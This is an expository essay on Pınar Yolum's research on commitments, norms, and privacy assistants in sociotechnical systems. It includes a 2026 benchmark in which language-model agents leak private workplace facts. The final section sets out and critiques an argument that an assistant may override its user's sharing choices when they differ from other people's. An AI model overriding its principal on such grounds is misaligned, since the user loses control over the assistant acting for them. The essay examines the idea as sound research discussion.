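# Pınar Yolum on norms, values and accountability in sociotechnical systems

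## How Yolum and Singh represent a duty between two agents

Pınar Yolum is a computer scientist and Professor of Trustworthy AI at Utrecht University. She works on software that acts for people and has to respect duties, social norms and human values. She received her doctorate in Raleigh, North Carolina, in June 2003, with a thesis on how authority and trust emerge in networks of referrals. Her entry in Utrecht University's catalogue of professors, *Prof. dr. P. Yolum Birbil*, dates her chair from May 2023. In her inaugural lecture, *Daring to Trust AI* (2024), she thanks her doctoral supervisor, Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University, and recalls roughly 15 years at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul before she moved to the Netherlands in 2018.

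Yolum studies sociotechnical systems, in which people and organisations interact through software, under social rules as well as code. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2015), Singh describes such a system as a microsociety of autonomous parties. The marketplace eBay is a familiar example, and its buyers and sellers are principals. An agent is software that makes decisions and acts for a principal, which can be a person or an organisation. A norm is a rule about what a party should or may do, and the party can break it. A value is something a person considers important, such as privacy or fairness, and can use to judge norms and actions.

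Yolum's lecture uses an example to distinguish norms from values. A doctor may ask a patient about her health but probably not about her salary, although both are private. Privacy is the value at stake in both questions, and the norm specifies which of them this doctor may ask this patient during a consultation. A program can check a record of the conversation for a question about salary, but it can't check "respect privacy" in the same way until someone has turned that value into norms.

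### The commitment

Yolum's early work with Singh concerns one kind of norm, the commitment, in which one party (the debtor) owes another (the creditor) a result if a stated condition is met. The notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). For example, C(Buyer, Seller, goods, pay) means the buyer owes the seller payment if the goods arrive. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, included another argument for the group whose rules apply to the two parties and which settles disputes between them. Yolum and Singh left the group out and used separate symbols for duties with and without a condition. Later papers use one symbol and write "true" where no condition remains.

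A commitment is a public fact about two parties, distinct from what the debtor wants or intends. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* illustrates this with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticket holder, yet it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 110 turn up, anyone can see, without access to the airline's plans or software, that it has broken its commitment to ten of them.

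The debtor creates a commitment, usually by sending a message. When the condition comes true, the commitment becomes detached, and the debtor now owes the result outright. The result discharges the commitment even if the condition never came true. If the commitment is detached and the result can no longer come about, the debtor has violated it. If the condition can no longer come true, the commitment expires.

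The creditor has no say in the creation of a commitment. Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose work brought social psychology into the field, argues that the creditor must accept it, because otherwise a debtor could "commit" to harming somebody. Singh replies that the creditor can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it, and that a shop's offer is in force before any customer responds.

Either party can change a commitment after it is made. The debtor can back out by cancelling it, or delegate it to a new debtor, as when a buyer leaves the payment to a bank. The creditor can release the debtor, or assign the claim to a new creditor, as when a shop sells its unpaid bills to a collection firm. In *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* (2004), Yolum and Singh define delegation as cancelling the old commitment and creating a new one, so the buyer drops out and the bank owes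 the money, even if the bank never agreed to. Singh's 1999 version had left delegation to the new debtor or the group. His lecture slides, *Norms and Organizations* (2025), add that the old debtor may stay liable.

### One purchase, three orders of events

Suppose that the buyer's commitment is the only one in force.

| Order of events | Step | State of C(Buyer, Seller, goods, pay) | Who owes what to whom |
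|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Buyer makes the commitment | Conditional | Nobody owes anything yet |
| Normal order | Goods arrive | Detached | Buyer owes Seller payment |
| | Buyer pays | Discharged | Nobody owes anything |
| Payment before delivery | Buyer pays | Discharged | Nobody owes anything, so Seller does not owe the goods |
| | Goods arrive | Already over | Nobody owes anything |
| Delivery without payment | Goods arrive | Detached | Buyer owes Seller payment |
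| | Buyer never pays | Violated | Buyer has failed in a duty to Seller |

A buyer who pays early has no claim to the goods. The commitment binds only the buyer, so a seller who takes the money and sends nothing has broken no norm. The buyer needs a commitment in the other direction, C(Seller, Buyer, pay, goods). Payment then both discharges the buyer's commitment and detaches the seller's, so the seller owes the buyer the goods.

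With this pair of commitments, though, neither party has to move first, and both can wait until the commitments expire. Yolum and Singh's own purchase protocol avoids this by making the buyer's commitment to pay, rather than the payment itself, the condition of the seller's commitment. Once the buyer has committed to pay on delivery, the seller owes the goods.

The last row of the table also depends on somebody knowing that the buyer will never pay, which in practice requires a deadline. Singh's slides show deadlines in Cupid, a language for norms with time limits. In the example, a seller commits to ship within four days of the buyer accepting and paying. One buyer in Singh's sample data accepts and pays for a pear on 2 June 2025, but the seller doesn't ship it. The query for violations returns that order with the date 7 June.

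### Protocols without a script

A protocol is a set of rules for an exchange of messages. Engineers often write one as a finite state machine, a diagram in which each message leads from one state to the next. In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) object that such a diagram fixes the order of the messages and leaves out what they mean. Their example is NetBill, a protocol for selling encrypted software over the internet. If we omit its banking steps, the customer first asks for a quote, the merchant gives one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then delivers the encrypted goods, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt that contains the decryption key.

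That sequence leaves out plenty of sensible behaviour. A merchant may want to advertise by sending a quote nobody asked for. A customer in a hurry may accept without asking the price, and a software firm may send a trial copy before discussing payment. An agent that follows the diagram cannot handle these cases because it has no information about what a message changes.

Yolum and Singh therefore drop the fixed order and give each message a meaning. They do this in the event calculus, a logic that Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986 for reasoning about what events start and end. Its central rule, slightly tidied, is

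HoldsAt(f, t3) ← Happens(a, t1, t2) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t2 < t3 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t3)

A fact f holds at time t3 if an event a that starts f happened earlier and no event has ended f since. Commitments are facts of this kind, with a few extra rules for how events change them. An event that brings about the condition ends the conditional commitment and starts an unconditional one. An event that brings about the result ends either kind of commitment without starting another.

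In NetBill, a merchant who sends a quote commits to sending the goods if the customer promises to pay for them, and to sending the receipt if the customer pays. A customer who accepts commits to paying if the goods arrive. Sending the goods also commits the merchant to sending the receipt if the customer pays, in case there was no earlier quote.

An agent can use these rules to plan. It names the state it wants to reach, and a planning program searches for events that lead there from the present state. In the 2004 article, Yolum and Singh started the planner from a blank state and set the goal of having the goods delivered, the money paid and the receipt sent. The planner found a route of five messages that starts with a quote, one of four that starts with an acceptance, and one of three that starts with the goods. None of these includes the request that begins NetBill. If another party does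 something unexpected, the agent plans again from the new state. For agents that cannot reason in logic, Yolum and Singh also offer a way, building on their *Commitment Machines*, to compile the rules into an ordinary finite state machine, but these agents cannot replan.

A plan reaches its goal only if the other parties cooperate, and they are obliged to honour only their commitments. Yolum and Singh consider a customer who pays before anything else has happened. The merchant has not yet committed to anything and may keep the money. If the merchant then delivers the goods, the delivery creates a commitment to send the receipt if the customer pays. But under the 2004 rules only a fresh payment could detach that commitment, so the customer holds encrypted software and has no claim to the key. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (2015), by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues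 including Singh, avoids this problem by treating a commitment as detached from the start if its condition is already true. Yolum and Singh instead propose a precondition that allows payment only after delivery. They keep it optional because a customer who trusts the merchant may be happy to pay at once.

In the 2002 paper, a run of the protocol is complete when no unconditional commitment is still open. If one is open at the end, somebody has violated the protocol. This test does not depend on the order of the messages, and an observer can apply it without reading any agent's code. It also covers endings that nobody planned. For example, a customer who has accepted and received the software can return it instead of paying. The return releases the customer from the debt, so no commitment remains open and the run is complete.

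However, debtors have a loophole, because cancelling a commitment just before the close also leaves nothing open. The 2002 definition of cancelling included a replacement commitment, but the 2004 rule does not, although Yolum and Singh remark there that compensation usually follows. Under Singh's stricter later criterion, an agent complies only if it discharges every commitment of its own that becomes detached, and cancelling does not count.

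Chesani, Mello and colleagues used the rules in *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus* (2009) to build a procedure that tracks the state of each commitment while an exchange is still going on. Chesani and colleagues added data and clock time in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (2012). They also observed that commitments had not yet been adopted, and attributed this to shortcomings in the existing languages.

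### Commitments that clash

Nothing in these rules stops a debtor from promising more than it can deliver. Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems* (2013), work through the problem for the members of a conference's programme committee, who review submitted papers for its chair. A member has two commitments:

- C(Member, Chair, paper assigned, paper reviewed)
- C(Member, Chair, author is a colleague, paper not reviewed)

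Günay and Yolum define commitments as conflicting when their conditions can hold together but their results cannot. If the chair assigns a member a colleague's paper, her duty to review assigned papers and the ban on reviewing colleagues' papers both become detached, and she must violate one of them. Limiting the duty to assigned papers by people who are not colleagues removes the conflict. Günay and Yolum also limit the ban to papers that the chair has assigned, which is unnecessary and would let a member review a colleague's paper that nobody had assigned to her.

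Their definition identifies possible clashes. A member who never receives a colleague's paper can keep both commitments, so the conjecture that nobody can fulfil all the commitments of such a role is too strong. It works better as a warning to the designer. Sometimes rewording the commitments can't fix the clash. For example, a member in a blind review must not see who the authors are, but assigning reviewers requires that information, so that task belongs in another role.

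Some duties clash only when the system is running. For example, a professor may owe her department both a lecture and her attendance at a conference that has accepted her paper, and then find that they are scheduled for the same morning. Günay and Yolum call a set of commitments feasible if some future course of events fulfils all of them. If the professor's commitments are not feasible, she can delegate the lecture to a teaching assistant who is able and free to give it. Günay and Yolum supply the agreement that the 2004 rule lacked by including in the assistant's role a prior commitment to take on what the professor delegates.

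If delegation fails, the professor can miss the lecture and commit to another one later. If that fails too, she has to choose which duty to break, either by following a ranking that the designer wrote into her role or by using her own judgment, for instance about whose opinion matters more to her. Even if she misses the lecture because of a ranking, her commitment to the department still counts as violated.

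### Duties that nobody can check

All of this assumes that somebody sees the relevant events. Singh's overview considers a merchant who commits to supplying the oldest cello string in stock. A customer who receives a string cannot tell how old the others were. Singh advises keeping such terms out of commitments and leaving them to the merchant's private policy, also because they would force every merchant to track the age of its stock. Omitting the term matters little for cello strings, but it would matter more where the creditor cares about what happens inside the debtor's system, as with a firm's promise not to read its customers' messages.

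Baldoni and colleagues treat a milder case, in which one party sees the event and another does not. A shopkeeper owes a client a delivery, and a courier makes it. The client sees the parcel arrive, but the shopkeeper does not know whether the shop has kept its commitment. A tracking notice supplies this information. The courier commits to the truth of the statement that the parcel has arrived, and the parties agree to treat that statement as if it were the delivery. The shopkeeper still depends on the courier's honesty, but a false notice now violates a commitment whose known debtor is the courier.

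Two agents can also disagree about a commitment when their messages cross. In Singh's slides, Alice offers Bob jam for $12 and then cancels while his payment is already on its way. Bob then believes Alice owes him jam, but Alice believes she doesn't. Yolum and Singh's rules avoid this problem by placing all events on a single timeline. *Tosca* (2017) describes a way to generate message protocols from commitments so that the parties draw compatible conclusions without a central record.

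### Why a norm must be breakable

Singh contrasts regimentation, which prevents agents from breaking a commitment, with regulation, which states a norm and deals with breaches when they occur. Suppose a car insurer wants to approve any replacement part that costs more than $500. Under regimentation, the ordering software blocks such parts until the insurer agrees, so a mechanic with an urgent repair has to wait. Under regulation, the mechanic has a duty to the insurer to request approval before ordering, but can still place an urgent order without it. The insurer can then see the breach and decide whether the emergency excused it.

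Singh lets debtors cancel commitments at will because the person who writes the norms of an open system does not write the agents. Principals bring their own agents, with their own policies, and may have good reasons to depart from a rule that the designer did not foresee when writing it. If an agent could not break the rule, its compliance would give the other parties no evidence of whether it deserves their trust. Singh therefore controls cancellation through its consequences. If a tsunami destroys the factory and the merchant refunds the customer, the marketplace can excuse the cancellation, but if the merchant cancels because the price has gone up, the marketplace can withdraw the merchant's credentials. *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* relaxes the definition of correctness in the same spirit, so that a system may count as sound if it returns to a good state after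 a violation.

Singh accepts blocking where one engineer builds all the agents, and even in open systems he describes agents as partially regimented. Yolum and Singh's precondition on payment is a small example of regimentation, since it stops the customer's software from paying before delivery. The case for blocking is strongest for actions that cannot be undone, such as sharing a photo that strangers then copy. It is weaker for payments, which a merchant can refund.

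## Detecting violations and learning unstated norms

An agent can block a harmful photo only if it can tell beforehand that posting it would break a norm. In *PRIGUARD*, Kökciyan and Yolum (2016) built this kind of check for social networks such as Facebook. They treat privacy as freedom from unwanted exposure, and they sort exposures by who posts the content and by whether it states the private fact or lets others infer it. A user may choose the wrong audience for her own picture, or a friend may tag her in a picture she wanted nobody to see. Her own picture may carry a geotag that records where she took it. A friend's post may combine with hers to reveal something that neither reveals alone.

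Kökciyan and Yolum recruited 330 Facebook users in Turkey through Facebook and asked whether they had met such situations. Of these users, 47% had shared content with the wrong settings, and 77% had been tagged in content that would reveal something private. The figures for the two kinds of inference, 99% and 96%, are for people who could draw such an inference from somebody else's post. This is weaker evidence than a count of people who had suffered the exposure themselves.

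### From a wish to a commitment

In PriGuard every user has an agent, and the network operator owes each user a set of commitments. The user picks a type of post and lists the people who may see it and the people who may not. Her agent turns each list into a commitment with the operator as debtor. Dennis, for example, wants his friends to see his pictures but not his location:

- C(Operator, Dennis, X is Dennis's friend and post P is about Dennis and contains a picture, X can see P)
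- C(Operator, Dennis, X is Dennis's friend and post P is about Dennis and reveals a location, X cannot see P)

The agent hides the post from anyone on both lists, such as a friend who is also a colleague, unless the user prefers otherwise.

Kökciyan and Yolum drop the older rule that the result alone fulfills a commitment, because under it an operator that showed Dennis's pictures to a stranger would have fulfilled its commitment. In PriGuard, a commitment is fulfilled only if both the condition and the result hold, and it is violated if the condition holds but the result does not. Showing the pictures to a stranger therefore neither fulfills nor violates the commitment, so Dennis needs a further one that bars strangers from seeing them.

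### Facts that nobody posted

PriGuard describes the network in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them. It contains facts such as that a bar is a location. A set of rules then derives new facts from the recorded ones. Kökciyan and Yolum call these rules norms, but most of them concern what follows from what, so "inference rules" is the clearer name. Three of them matter for Dennis:

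- **Tagging rule:** a post is about anyone tagged in its picture.
- **Geotag rule:** a post with a geotagged picture reveals a location.
- **Companion rule:** if Dennis shares a picture with Charlie tagged in it, and Charlie shares a post that reveals a location, then Charlie's post is also about Dennis.

Suppose Charlie posts a geotagged photo, tags Dennis and lets everyone see it. Under the tagging and geotag rules, the post counts as being about Dennis and revealing a location. Eve is Dennis's friend, so the operator's commitment to Dennis requires it to hide the post from her. Because she can see it, the operator has violated that commitment.

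Kökciyan and Yolum describe a harder case without a geotag. Dennis posts a picture and tags Charlie in it, and Charlie then wants to share his own location with everyone. Neither post mentions Dennis's location, but under the companion rule Charlie's post is also about Dennis, and PriGuard finds the violation before Charlie publishes. Charlie can exclude Eve from the audience or drop the post, or Dennis can take down his picture. Read literally, Dennis's commitment also bars Charlie, who is another of Dennis's friends, from seeing Charlie's own post, though Kökciyan and Yolum list only Eve.

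The companion rule has no condition about time. If Dennis took his picture last summer, Charlie's location today doesn't indicate where Dennis is now, but the rule still reports a violation. PriGuard can also miss real exposures because it does not analyse images. If Charlie posts a concert photo of Alice without tagging her, PriGuard doesn't detect the exposure until somebody adds the tag. Kökciyan and Yolum suggest repeating the check from time to time, like a virus scan.

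### Searching outward from the user

PriGuard turns each commitment into a statement that the operator has violated it, meaning that the condition holds but the result does not. A social network records who can see a post but not who cannot, and ontology software does not normally treat a missing fact as false. So PriGuard first draws all its inferences and then runs a database query that does. For Dennis's pictures, the query looks for a picture post about Dennis and a friend who is not recorded as able to see it.

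The search begins with the user and her own posts. If the query finds no violation, PriGuard adds her direct contacts with their posts and relationships, draws the inferences again and repeats the query. It continues to contacts of contacts until it finds a violation or reaches a depth limit. Kökciyan and Yolum prove that every violation the algorithm reports is real and that a search without a limit will find a violation if one exists. Both proofs assume that the inference rules are correct, so they do not rule out the false alarm about last summer's picture.

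Kökciyan and Yolum tested PriGuard on five real networks, the smallest with 535 users and the largest with 65,328 users and about 1.4 million relationships. In each they planted the same violation, a public picture that tags a friend who wants her pictures hidden. A search of direct contacts found it every time, in 4 to 19 milliseconds. A search of the whole network took between 30 milliseconds and 26 seconds. The test used one scripted case, so it did not measure how many violations PriGuard would miss or falsely report among real posts. Kökciyan and Yolum also compared which exposures PriGuard, Facebook and two research systems could detect. Only PriGuard could detect the exposure that results from combining two posts.

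In 2014, Özgür Kafalı, Akın Günay and Yolum built an earlier tool, PROTOSS, which uses model checking, in which a program explores the states that a system can reach. This makes it suitable for predicting violations that may be several steps away, such as one that follows a new friendship and then a reshared post. However, Kökciyan and Yolum point out that even a small network has a huge number of states. PriGuard is much faster because it examines one state at a time, either the present one or the one that a proposed action would produce, but it does not search through longer sequences of actions.

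### Norms from past decisions

PriGuard works only if users have stated their wishes, and many people never change their privacy settings. It also cannot settle a disagreement between co-owners. If Charlie wants everyone to see the concert photo and Alice wants nobody to, the operator cannot satisfy both, and Alice can only ask Charlie to take it down. Agents could bid or negotiate, but they would have to do so again for every photo. Ulusoy and Yolum (2020), in *Norm-based Access Control*, instead look for norms in decisions that groups have already made.

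Ulusoy and Yolum's system, PriNor, describes each item by its co-owners and by tags with strengths, such as 77% nightlife and 12% party. It uses four kinds of norm, which they adapt from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela.

| Kind of norm | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule norm | The network operator | Nobody may share violent content |
| Social norm | Past decisions across the network | People do not share content that shows alcohol |
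| Prudential norm | Past decisions of particular co-owners | Alice and Bob do not share content about work |
| Moral norm | One user's own preferences, which stay private to her agent | Alice does not want friends to see content about work |

When Alice wants to post a photo that she co-owns with Bob and Carol, her agent looks for a rule norm that applies, then a prudential norm, then a social norm. If it finds none, the three agents make a group decision, for example by voting, and each votes according to its user's moral norms. The result is added to the record from which new norms form. Ulusoy and Yolum put social norms ahead of personal preferences because they wanted to measure how much social norms can contribute. They accept that an individualistic agent might check its user's preferences first.

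To find social norms, PriNor treats each past decision as a point in a space with one dimension for each tag, and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to group nearby points into clusters. If at least 66% of the decisions in a cluster agree, PriNor derives a norm from it. It then divides the remaining decisions into smaller clusters and tries again. Older decisions count for less, with a weight of e^(−t/S), where t is the age of the decision and S controls how quickly the weight falls. With S at 720 hours, a decision to share from an hour ago has a weight of almost 1, and a refusal from 1,000 hours ago has a weight of about 0.25. Together they count as 80% in favour of sharing.

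Prudential norms use the same threshold, applied to a group's own record of decisions. A decision by only some of the co-owners counts for less, perhaps half if one person was missing. This discount has no effect when the record contains only decisions by the same smaller group, because it reduces the count and the total by the same proportion. In one of Ulusoy and Yolum's examples, a norm between Alice and Bob against sharing content about work also determines whether an item that Carol co-owns is shared. Carol loses no privacy in that case, but a norm in favour of sharing could expose her based on decisions she had no part in.

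An agent that finds a social norm does not have to follow it. It can calculate a probability of doing so:

probability = α × (similarity × majority) + (1 − α) × own preferences

"Majority" is the share of decisions in the cluster that agree, and "similarity" measures how close the new item is to the cluster's centre. The last term is the fraction of the user's moral norms that concern similar content, made negative if they contradict the social norm. A negative total counts as zero. The user sets α, and a high value favours society's norms over her own. With α at 0.8, a majority of 0.84, a similarity of 0.5 and no relevant preferences, Alice's agent follows the norm about a third of the time.

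Using a fraction means, oddly, that each preference Alice states on other subjects gives less weight to one that conflicts with the norm. If she has stated 20 preferences and exactly one forbids what the norm allows, the last term is −0.05, and the probability falls only from 0.34 to 0.33. Her agent could therefore override a wish she had stated precisely.

Ulusoy and Yolum simulated 100 agents and 10,000 items, each with two to five random co-owners who vote when no norm applies. They gave some agents identical preferences and the rest random ones. When 10% of agents had identical preferences and agents followed every norm that passed the 66% threshold, norms settled about 30% of the decisions. That share rose to 63% when 30% of agents had identical preferences, and to 90% when half did.

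A decision counted as correct if it matched the result of the vote that the co-owners would otherwise have held. With 30% identical preferences and α at 0.2, social norms settled 42% of all decisions, and 91% of those were correct. With α at 0.8, they settled 67%, of which 84% were correct. Heavier reliance on social norms raised errors from under 4% of all decisions to about 10%. Prudential norms were correct at least 98% of the time, which is unsurprising because the simulated users never changed their minds.

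In a second test, Ulusoy and Yolum used a friendship network of 347 Facebook users and 29,864 images that study participants had labelled private or public. Social norms eventually settled 70% to 75% of the decisions, and their errors made up 1% to 3.5% of the total. Tags such as "baby" and "child" produced norms against sharing, while "city" and "nature" produced norms in favour of it. These norms look sensible, but Ulusoy and Yolum had assigned the images to random groups of friends and did not ask real users whether they accepted the norms.

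### Common behaviour and right behaviour

Sharing a certain kind of photo is not right just because most people do it. The simulations cannot test whether sharing is right, because they define a correct decision as one that agrees with the majority of the co-owners. If two people outvote a third about a photo of all three, the result counts as a success. Yolum gives another reason for doubt in her inaugural lecture when she describes the privacy paradox, in which people say they care strongly about privacy but disclose more than their stated wishes would allow. An agent that learns norms from behaviour may repeat this oversharing.

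Ulusoy and Yolum reply that no privacy norm suits everybody, whereas everyone gains from driving on the same side of the road. They insist that an agent must always be free to decline a privacy norm, because following one can harm people with unusual needs. They recommend learned norms mainly for users who do not know their own preferences or who face too many decisions. They added the freedom to decline to their earlier approach in *Emergent Privacy Norms for Collaborative Systems* (2019), which also lacked prudential norms and the ageing of old decisions.

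This reply works for a user who has settled views and sets α low, but less well for one without settled views, whose agent has no basis for declining and will tend to copy the majority. The worked calculation also uses only the preferences of Alice, who uploads the item. Ulusoy and Yolum do not explain how Bob or Carol could object before her agent applies a social norm to content that also belongs to them.

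### Choosing the context

A norm about a type of content can still give the wrong answer, because the same fact may be appropriate in one setting and not in another. In Yolum's example, a doctor may ask about a patient's health but not her salary. A bank considering the same woman for a mortgage may ask about her salary but has no good reason to see her blood tests. An assistant that simply marked her salary "private" would correctly withhold it from the doctor but wrongly withhold it from the bank too. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, calls the underlying principle contextual integrity. She holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person originally shared it. Whether it fits depends partly on who sends the information, who receives it and whom it concerns.

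The assistant then has to work out which setting it is in. Kökciyan and Yolum (2020), in *TURP*, consider this problem for the Internet of Things, which includes the connected devices in a smart home. They argue that these devices are too numerous, varied and changeable for anyone to write suitable privacy policies in advance. In her lecture, Yolum describes an assistant that gathers information from its surroundings, including rules, background knowledge and ordinary text. Each piece of information may point to a different context. The assistant chooses among the competing contexts and applies the norms of the one it chooses, even if the user has given no instruction for the situation.

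Suppose a nurse has an appointment with a cardiologist at the hospital where she works. Her phone's location suggests that she is working, but her calendar suggests that she is seeing a doctor. If a hospital device asks for her medical history, the assistant should refuse if she is working but may agree if she is at her appointment. If it mistakes the context, it will apply a valid norm in the wrong situation, so it needs to judge how far to trust each clue. Kökciyan and Yolum returned to the problem in 2022 in *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions*, this time with assistants that work with their users.

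### Language-model agents in a shared workplace

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested whether language models respect context when a team of colleagues shares one system of agents. Their benchmark contains 265 invented workplace scenarios. Each fact has labels for whether the task requires it and who may see it. Scheduling a meeting, for example, requires the fact that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not the fact that she has a medical appointment. The users all cooperate, and every task can be completed without leaking anything.

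Gupta and colleagues ran eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with a strong instruction to protect privacy. In one design, a single agent served everyone. In the others, each user had an agent, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly. A run failed if it leaked a fact the task did not require, exposed any fact to the wrong user, or missed a fact the task required. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and the design. The single agent failed by definition, since all the users had access to it, but every model also failed at least 79.6% of runs in the other designs.

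On average, the single agent leaked 36.8% of the facts the task did not require, compared with 26.4% for agents with a coordinator and 19.0% for agents that communicated directly. The separate agents also found fewer of the required facts. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked 9.2% when its agents communicated directly, but it collected 53.9% of the required facts, down from 97.0% as a single agent.

As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a required fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. When Gupta and colleagues gave directly communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents a mixture of private and shared memory, exposures to the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the strength of the privacy instruction.

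Gupta and colleagues did not test commitments or a checker like PriGuard, so we can only infer whether explicit norms would prevent these failures. Explicit norms would probably help most with exposure to the wrong user. PriGuard's commitments already specify who may see what, and a system could check them before an agent sends a message or writes to shared memory. The difficulty is recognising private facts in free text, whereas PriGuard could rely on tags. The language models that Gupta and colleagues used to detect such facts agreed with the human majority on 88.7% of decisions, so a similar checker would also make mistakes. People would also have to agree on the norms, but the human annotators matched the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact in only 80.6% of cases.

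Explicit norms would probably help less with facts that a task does not require, because someone must first determine what each task requires. Gupta and colleagues supplied that knowledge in a task about assigning work tickets by removing the private details and attaching a privacy cue to each fact. Leaks fell substantially, but the researchers regard this condition as idealised. PriNor's learned norms would be a poor substitute because they depend on the type of content and the relationship between co-owners, and do not depend on why someone wants the information.

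When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, two existing output filters cut its leak rate from 24.8% to about 6%. However, the share of required facts it collected fell from 97.0% to 77.9% with one filter and 74.6% with the other. A norm checker would risk the same loss unless its norms were precise enough for it to remove the medical appointment and keep the hour.

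## When a user's wishes conflict with other people's values

Even a precise norm does not settle a disagreement between two people who want opposite things done with the same photo. Suppose Bob takes a photo at a party and wants to post it, but Alice, who is in it, objects. Bob's privacy assistant, the agent that helps him decide what to share and with whom, works for him. Yolum argues in her lecture that it must still consider Alice, because everyone in a party photo co-owns it as much as the person who took it. Aydın, Ulusoy and colleagues, including Yolum (2025), also reject the assumption that the sharer's privacy settings should decide.

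Yolum wants an assistant to understand why the other co-owners disagree and then accept their decision. But if Alice's assistant did the same, the two would swap positions. Someone has to yield, and Yolum and her co-authors have tried several ways to determine who should and how much.

### Trading favours

In *Preserving Privacy as Social Responsibility in Online Social Networks*, Keküllüoğlu, Kökciyan and Yolum (2018) let the assistants bargain over who sees the photo. In a version of their example, Bob wants to show it to ten people. Alice has two rules, each with a weight from 1 to 10. She does not want colleagues to see her leisure photos (weight 6) or Errol to see any photo of her (weight 3). The ten include Errol and two of her colleagues, David and Irene.

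Each assistant gives a proposal a score between 0 and 1. Bob's score is the fraction of his original audience that remains. Alice's is

1 − (sum of weight × unwanted viewers, over her broken rules) / (10 × unwanted viewers at the start)

Bob's first proposal gives Alice 1 − (6×2 + 3×1)/(10×3) = 0.5. She accepts nothing below 0.8, and Bob accepts nothing below 0.7. If her assistant raises only her most serious complaint, Bob's assistant removes David and Irene. Bob then has 0.8 and Alice 0.9, so they agree and Errol sees the photo. If her assistant raises everything at once, Bob's assistant removes Errol too, which leaves Bob at exactly 0.7 and Alice at 1. The result therefore depends on how Alice's assistant opens the bargaining, even though nobody's wishes change.

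Neither method takes into account who gave way last time. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues use points to keep track of this. Alice and Bob start with five points each, and whoever posts a photo gives the other points for the exposure. With the default settings, one point is worth 0.1 to either of them. Alice's assistant asks for three points to raise her score from 0.5 to 0.8. Bob's score falls from 1 to 0.7, he agrees, and all ten people see the photo. When he wants to post a similar photo, he has only two points left. His assistant removes David from the audience and offers both points, and Alice accepts. Bob now has no points. Until he earns more from photos that Alice posts of him, he has to cut the audience enough for her to agree without receiving any.

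Reciprocity therefore protects Alice less on the first photo than simple bargaining would, because it gives her points for an exposure that bargaining would have reduced. This is reasonable if the sacrifices are small, as Keküllüoğlu and colleagues expect. But if Alice could lose her job over the photo, no later favour from Bob will make up for it. She can guard against this by telling her assistant to place little value on points.

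Keküllüoğlu and colleagues simulated 25 pairs of friends in a network of 50 Facebook users, with privacy rules drawn from interviews with ten people they knew. Every post broke the other person's rules. They compared bargaining with the usual practice, in which the uploader decides alone, and measured "preserved privacy" as

Bob's score × Alice's score × (1 − the difference between them)

Bargaining did better overall than letting the uploader decide alone, and the method that raises every complaint at once improved significantly when points were added. But simple bargaining did worse than the uploader's sole decision when at least one of the pair wanted to remove most of the audience. Such pairs often failed to agree, so the photo stayed offline. That outcome scores 0 for Bob and 1 for Alice, so the formula gives 0 even though Alice's privacy is intact. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues conclude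 that a society of cooperating users preserves privacy better, but they measured how well and how evenly the outcome satisfies both people. Under their system, Bob can also ignore the bargaining and post the photo anyway.

### Bidding for a decision

Bargaining in pairs gets harder as more people appear in the photo. *PANO* (Ulusoy and Yolum, 2018) instead uses an auction in which each assistant bids on its user's behalf. It modifies the Clarke tax, a method from economics that charges people whose bids change the result. Suppose that, in the standard version, Bob bids 10 and Carol bids 4 for sharing, while Alice bids 15 against it. Alice wins by 15 to 14. Without her, sharing would have won by 14 to 0, so she pays 14. The tax discourages exaggeration because if privacy were worth only 12 to her, bidding 15 would make her pay 14 for it.

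Ulusoy and Yolum also keep separate budgets for separate groups, so that Bob cannot use credit from his dealings with Carol against Alice. Even so, Alice may have to spend credit in an auction to keep a photo of herself private. If she objects often, she may run out of credit before she can make an objection that matters just as much as her earlier ones.

People would soon tire of bidding on every photo. In *PANOLA* (2022), Ulusoy and Yolum's assistant learns to bid for them through reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour according to the results of its earlier bids. It takes its first bids from the user's privacy policy, then learns the user's preferences and changes its strategy. It also adapts to different kinds of user, since some need more help than others. In simulations with social-network content, these assistants produced what Ulusoy and Yolum describe as privacy-respecting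 sharing. But simulations can't show whether a real Bob would accept a result that his own assistant had brought about against his wishes.

### May the assistant overrule Bob?

Yolum thinks it sometimes may. In her lecture she describes PANOLA as able to check whether a user's choices are really the best ones and whether other users act similarly. If they do not, it can override the user to preserve privacy. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

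1. Some users know little about privacy and have no wish to learn.
2. An assistant that only copied such a user's choices would be no better informed than the user.
3. It can learn from other people's assistants instead.
4. If a user's choice differs from what others do, it is probably a poor one.
5. An assistant should not carry out a request that is inappropriate or that would harm the user or other people.
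6. The assistant may therefore override the user.

Yolum does not state premise 4, but the conclusion depends on it, and it is the weakest step. Bob may photograph parties for a living, in which case his unusual habits don't indicate ignorance. In Ulusoy and Yolum's work on learned norms, agents can decline a norm in such cases. The comparison with society may not help Alice either, because if most people post party photos, Bob is behaving normally and she is the exception.

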